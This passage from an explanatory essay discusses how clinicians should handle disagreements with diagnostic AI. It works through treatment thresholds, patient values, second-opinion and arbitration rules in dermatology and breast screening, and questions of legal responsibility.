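Marwaha and colleagues conclude that algorithms must not only make accurate recommendations but also change physicians' minds when the physicians are wrong. Changing only those minds is hard. In the dermatology experiment, supportive citations changed more physicians' minds, including those of physicians who had been right. Making an algorithm more persuasive is an improvement only if it persuades more when it is right than when it is wrong. Marwaha and colleagues suggest structured procedures for handling conflict, and the German screening alert is a simple example.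 The radiologist had to record her own reading before she saw the contradiction, look again at a marked part of the image, and then accept or reject the alert. She spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that triggered the alert, compared with 16 seconds on those the software had tagged as normal.

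## Does deciding whom to believe settle how to treat the patient?

A dermatologist can believe that a mole is probably benign and still be right to remove it, because a needless biopsy leaves a small scar, while a missed melanoma can kill the patient. How likely melanoma must be before she should act depends on how these harms compare, which she can't learn from any track record.

### The treatment threshold

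Let p be the probability that a patient has a disease, N the harm of acting needlessly on someone who doesn't have it, and M the harm of missing it in someone who does. The expected harm of acting is (1 − p)N, and the expected harm of doing nothing is pM. The clinician should therefore act when

p / (1 − p) > N / M

The left side is the odds of disease. M covers only the harm that acting now would have prevented, so it is small even for a dangerous tumour if doctors could treat it equally well next year.

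In an earlier example, the algorithm alone flagged 885 of 10,000 patients, and about 14 of them had the disease, which is about 61 healthy patients for each sick one. Recalling all of them for another test is right if a missed case is more than about 61 times as bad as a needless recall, even though any given flag is almost certainly false. It is easy to believe that a missed case is that much worse when the disease is fatal but curable if caught early and the test is quick and painless, but much harder when the disease is slow and the test can itself cause injury.

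Suppose that one mole in ten is malignant, and that missing a melanoma is 20 times as bad as a needless biopsy. The dermatologist should then biopsy any mole with more than about a 5% chance of being malignant.

| What she has to go on | Chance of malignancy | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Her own verdict of "benign" | 2.7% | Leave it |
| Her verdict, and the classifier's label "benign" | 0.3% | Leave it |
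| Her verdict, and the classifier's label "malignant" | 20% | Biopsy |

The label "malignant" changes what she should do, although she should still think the mole is probably benign.

How much weight her own reading deserves makes no difference to this decision. A preemptionist, who ignores that reading, would put the chance of malignancy at 50%, while someone who counts both readings would put it at 20%, and both figures are far above the 5% threshold. The dispute matters more when the action is drastic. If the spot were under a toenail, the only choices were to amputate the toe or leave it, and a needless amputation were a third as bad as a missed melanoma, the threshold would be 25%. The preemptionist would then amputate, and someone who counted both readings would not. A sensible doctor would take a sample first. Clinicians can often avoid acting on a disputed belief by finding a less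 drastic step that settles the dispute.

### What the patient needs to know

The photograph doesn't show how much this patient would mind a scar, or how well she could live with a one-in-five chance of melanoma. If the threshold depends on these things, she has to help set it. Bjerring and Busch think black-box systems make this difficult. In patient-centred medicine, doctor and patient share information and deliberate together until they reach a decision that suits the patient's values. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who meets her obligation to follow a superior system will violate this ideal.

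Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient called Mary. A network trained on the records of millions of people estimates that she has a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. Her doctor adopts the estimate because the network is much more accurate than any human expert. When Mary asks why her risk is so high, he can only cite the network's past accuracy. In another version, the network ranks treatments by their chance of success and puts surgical removal of both breasts far above the hormone treatment that Mary would prefer. The doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but can't explain why the hormone treatment scored so badly. Bjerring and Busch conclude that Mary can't make a properly informed decision.

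Mary has more information to base a choice on than they allow. If surgery succeeds in 90% of women like her and hormones in 60%, she can weigh that difference against the loss of her breasts without knowing the reason for it, and she could reasonably choose either treatment. But without knowing why hormones succeed less often, she can't tell whether the reason applies to her. For example, hormones might fail mostly in women who stop taking them, and Mary might be sure that she would continue. A doctor who knew this could tell her that 60% was too pessimistic in her case.

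Bjerring and Busch also say that a doctor may think the network's recommendation is best but fear that his patient will reject it because nobody can explain it. He might then recommend a less effective treatment that he can explain.

Their conflict is partly between two obligations. The obligation to follow a superior system concerns the doctor's judgment about the facts, such as which treatment is most likely to remove the cancer. It doesn't follow that he should recommend that treatment to a woman who also cares about other things. Bjerring and Busch accept that doctor and patient can look for an alternative when a system's recommendation conflicts with the patient's values. They also mention Ploug and Holm's proposal that patients have a right to withdraw from AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment altogether.

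In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma ask whether a doctor should tell the patient when she disagrees with the software. Their example is a 68-year-old whose symptoms could come from the heart or the gut. The doctor suspects the gut and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the software warns of a heart problem and advises immediate admission. They leave the question open, noting that agreement among experts tends to increase patients' trust. The threshold suggests that the doctor should mention the warning. She may be right that the gut is to blame and still be wrong to send the patient home, if there is a 5% chance of a heart attack and missing one is far worse than a night in hospital. If the software's warning raised the estimate to 5%, the patient needs to know about it to weigh the options properly.

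### When the dispute is about treatment

The dermatologist and the classifier disagree about a fact. Pozzi and colleagues chose the case of Dr Parker to show that many clinical disagreements are not of this kind. Dr Parker and the hypothetical AI system agree that her patient has a small clot in the lung, but disagree about whether to give a full dose of blood thinners or only monitor the patient. Untreated lung clots can kill up to 30% of patients, but clots this small may not need treatment, and blood thinners can cause serious bleeding. Clinical guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

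The system's accuracy can't settle how to treat the patient, because that also depends on how bad each possible harm would be. Suppose that full treatment would prevent two dangerous clots in every 100 such patients and cause three serious bleeds (these figures are illustrative). Treatment is then right if a dangerous clot is more than 1.5 times as bad as a serious bleed. Dr Parker could accept all the system's probabilities and still reject its recommendation because she weighs the harms differently. Pozzi and colleagues point out that both courses are cautious, since treatment guards against a clot and monitoring guards against a bleed. This patient has bled before and is worried about the drugs, and no test of the system's accuracy could show that the patient is wrong to care more about bleeding.

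But part of the dispute may be factual. Dr Parker might think the drugs would cause eight bleeds per 100 patients like hers, not three. On that question, the estimate of a system with a better record deserves more weight than hers, unless she knows something about the patient that the system doesn't take into account. So when a doctor rejects a recommended treatment, it is worth asking whether she expects a different outcome or values the same outcomes differently.

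Pozzi and colleagues use the case to criticise three policies for handling disagreement. They think deferring to the system treats good performance as expertise and leaves out what the patient has told the doctor. Always overruling the system gives up whatever it could have added. Seeking a second opinion takes time, and the second physician may recommend a third treatment, which leaves Dr Parker with a second disagreement.

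Pozzi and colleagues' deeper objection is that all three policies assume the doctor must choose between her own judgment and the algorithm's. Dr Parker might instead treat the recommendation as a reason to reconsider, and prescribe a short course of blood thinners, which carries a lower risk of bleeding. In other cases, a doctor could repeat a test, gather more evidence or refer the patient to another specialist. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that medicine shouldn't have a standard protocol for every disagreement of this kind.

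However, a compromise is not necessarily safer. A short course might cause some bleeding and still fail to prevent a dangerous clot, so Dr Parker would need evidence that it works, as she would for any other treatment.

Their critique is also much weaker when the dispute is purely diagnostic. Pozzi and colleagues rightly remark that illness isn't binary, because cancers have stages and grades, but a mole is usually either malignant or not, and a pathologist can find out which. If the dermatologist and the classifier disagree about that, they can't both be partly right. The patient's values affect whether to do a biopsy but not what it will show. So the dermatologist needs to take the classifier's better record into account when she makes the diagnosis, though that record doesn't settle how to treat the patient.

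The suggestion to gather more evidence works better for moles than for clots, because a biopsy can settle the diagnosis and waiting a few days for the result does little harm. But the advice against a standard protocol is hard to follow in a large screening programme, where readers may disagree about thousands of patients. Such a programme needs some procedure, even if doctors can depart from it.

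### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose a rule of disagreement, under which a second physician is consulted whenever an AI system disagrees with the physician in charge. The two physicians, who can exchange reasons, would then settle the matter. If the system confirms the diagnosis, nothing more is needed, which would save physicians the work of giving a second opinion.

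Kempt and Nagel defend the rule with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees but dies before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel think we wouldn't allow the physician to adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it.

The analogy seems to support the opposite conclusion. Suppose a pathologist with an excellent record wrote "melanoma" on a report and died that evening. Nobody could question the pathologist any longer, but the diagnosis would be just as likely to be right, so nobody would throw the report away. The physician in charge could act on the report and take responsibility for relying on it.

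Even so, the rule might lead to better diagnoses. Suppose that a second dermatologist, also right 80% of the time, decides the 26 disagreements in every 100 moles. If her errors are independent of the first dermatologist's and the classifier's, she will be right about 21 of the 26. The clinic then gets 93 of the 100 moles right, compared with 90 if the first dermatologist always defers. But if the second dermatologist makes all the same errors as the first, she will be right about only 8 of the 26. The clinic then gets 80 moles right, the same as without the classifier.

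If the second dermatologist repeats the first one's verdict on more than about 22% of the disputed moles, and judges the rest independently, the clinic would do better to defer to the algorithm every time. Repetition is more likely if the two trained together, or if the second dermatologist knows what the first one decided. Of five British breast screening services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, only one had its readers work blind to each other's verdicts.

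The harm from the delay that Pozzi and colleagues object to depends on the disease and the clinic. A week's wait matters little for most moles but could be fatal for a patient with a large clot. Human opinions can be slow even when a service runs normally. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports that mammography software took 17.7 minutes on average to complete a reading, while the first human reader took 2.08 days. Kempt and Nagel accept that their rule gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive. They would also waive it where no doctor is available, because some medical care is better than none.

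Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that the rule requires no check when the physician and the system agree. The two can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. Jongsma and Sand think agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, so the rule should require a second physician in both cases. AI would then make diagnosis slower, and they see this as a possible reason to reject the rule.

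The dermatologist and the classifier can both be wrong when they agree, but agreement doesn't need the same scrutiny as disagreement. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong about only 2 of the 74 moles on which they agree, so a second dermatologist would have to review, on average, at least 37 of these moles for each error she caught. The first dermatologist is wrong about 18 of the 26 disputed moles.

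The objection is stronger when the errors overlap. In the worst case, the classifier misreads only moles that the dermatologist also misreads. They then disagree about 10 moles, and the other 90 include 10 shared errors that the rule would never catch. A second dermatologist with the same training might miss them too. A clinic could estimate how common such errors are by following up a random sample of patients whose moles both the dermatologist and the classifier called benign.

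### Arbitration in breast screening

British breast screening has long used a similar procedure. Two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree, the case goes to a further review, called arbitration, to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Some services also arbitrate cases in which both readers want a recall.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested software as a replacement for the second reader. They used old mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres, with records showing which women later had cancer. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to them. The final decisions were about as good with the software as with two human readers. Screening with the software recalled 49.2% of the women with cancer and cleared 96.8% of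 the others, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two human readers. Both cancer figures are low because they include cancers found up to three years later. The software created many more arbitrations, but the researchers estimate that total reading time would still have fallen by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other.

The software had also flagged many cancers that the original screening had missed, but arbitration removed most of this advantage. The missed cancers either caused symptoms before the woman's next screening or were found at that screening. Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged about a third of the women with these cancers, while two human readers had flagged about one in seven. After arbitration, about 8% were still flagged with the first reader and the software, and about 6% with two human readers.

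In all, the arbitrators rejected 93 recalls that the software had got right. Some of these rejections are understandable, because in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer the researchers knew the location of, the software had marked only the wrong places. But in another 24 it had marked only the cancer. The arbitrators had similar training to the original readers and were looking at the same images, and apparently they often couldn't see the cancer either.

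The arbitrators' additional evidence may even have misled them. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the software couldn't use, and in about two-thirds of those cases the arbitrators said the earlier images had changed their decision. Warren and colleagues suggest that the arbitrators may have seen no change between the old and new images and been reassured. So evidence that the system didn't consider, which is one of Lange's reasons not to defer, can also mislead clinicians.

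The arbitrators also correctly rejected 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false recalls, so they avoided about 25 needless recalls for every correct one they rejected. By the threshold rule, their rejections did more good than harm overall if losing the chance to find one of those cancers early was less than 25 times as bad as a needless recall. The ratio may have been more favorable, because a recall might not have led doctors to all 93 cancers. If recalls would have revealed only the 48 that the software is known to have located, at least in part, the arbitrators avoided about 48 needless recalls for each chance they lost to find a cancer early.

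Arbitrators generally dismiss cancers less readily. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, they recognised 91.2% of the cancers in the flagged mammograms they reviewed and cleared 52.5% of the women without cancer.

Clinicians may need stronger evidence to act on a warning from software than on one from a colleague. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, radiologists met to discuss every mammogram that a radiologist or the software had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the software had flagged. Among the women recalled, 3.4% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. For invasive cancers alone, the figures were 3.07% and 13%, according to Diagnostic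 Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

A needless recall does a woman the same harm whoever flagged her mammogram, so the threshold for recall should be the same too. These figures suggest that the radiologists set a higher threshold when the software raised the flag, but they don't prove it, because the women the radiologists didn't recall may have been at much lower risk than those they did. The researchers plan to count the cancers that appear later in both groups, which would show whether the radiologists dismissed too many of the software's warnings.

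### A rule fixed in advance

A clinic can decide beforehand what to do after each software output, rather than leave each conflict to a second person's judgement. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, the panel had to discuss every mammogram that the software gave its top score of 10, but could decide whether to recall the patient. Lehnen and colleagues also describe a study by Ng and colleagues in which a single radiologist reviewed the mammograms that only the software had flagged. With this review, screening found 7% more cancers than ordinary double reading.

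The Swedish MASAI trial applied its rule earlier, before any radiologist had formed an opinion. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that software scored the mammograms of about 53,000 women from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could also see the software's findings, but the score alone determined only how many of them read the images, not whether a woman was judged to have cancer.

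HealthDay's *AI Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a trial that compared the rates of cancers that screening missed and doctors found before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading. These results show that AI support was no worse by this measure, which is what the trial was designed to test, but they are weaker evidence that it was better.

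A fixed rule is easier to test and correct than a panel's judgement. Lehnen and colleagues found no cancers in one group of top-scoring mammograms, those in which the software had marked only calcium deposits and rated them less suspicious. Several cancers scored 9, just below the cutoff. If the rule had left out that group and added suspected masses with a score of 9, the software would have flagged 107 of the 115 cancers instead of 102. It would also have flagged 536 more mammograms. Since the researchers devised this version of the rule after seeing the results, it may do less well with other women.

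### Who answers for the result?

Members of a panel may share a decision, but Kempt and Nagel write that for most clinical purposes the physician in charge remains legally liable, even if a second opinion influenced her. They consider the argument that she is less to blame for following a wrong output when the system has proved accurate, because its accuracy gave her good reason to believe the output. They reply that she must still make a diagnosis herself, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for a mistake.

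But a doctor can be responsible for a decision without having made the diagnosis behind it. A surgeon who operates because of a pathologist's report hasn't examined the tissue, yet she still has to answer for relying on that laboratory and for checking that the report was about the right patient. The dermatologist could likewise answer for deferring by pointing to the classifier's record on moles of this kind and showing that she had checked for any known reason to distrust it.

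Official guidance mostly protects the doctor's power to overrule an algorithm. Pozzi and colleagues quote the American Medical Association, which recommended in 2024 that, with few exceptions, a person able to override an AI model's output should take part in medical decisions. The World Health Organization also asked in 2021 that clinicians be able to override AI systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act gives the people who oversee a high-risk system the same power "in any particular situation". A doctor with this power has no duty to use it, and if she defers after considering the case, she has still exercised her judgement.

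Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Fear of blame can change what a doctor does without changing what she believes. Suppose again that a missed melanoma is 20 times as bad for the patient as a needless biopsy, but that the dermatologist treats it as 40 times as bad because she fears a lawsuit. She will biopsy a mole when the odds of malignancy exceed 1 to 40 instead of 1 to 20. Among moles that she judges benign on her own, the odds are 1 to 36, so she would biopsy all of them without consulting the classifier.

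The classifier's label adds to this pressure, because a lawyer could use it against her if she overruled it and the patient had melanoma. If she removed a harmless mole because of a false alarm, the patient would have much less reason to sue. A hospital could adopt a treatment threshold as policy to reduce the defensive deferring that Grote and Berens feared. A dermatologist who left a mole in place because the risk was below the threshold could then cite the policy in her defense.
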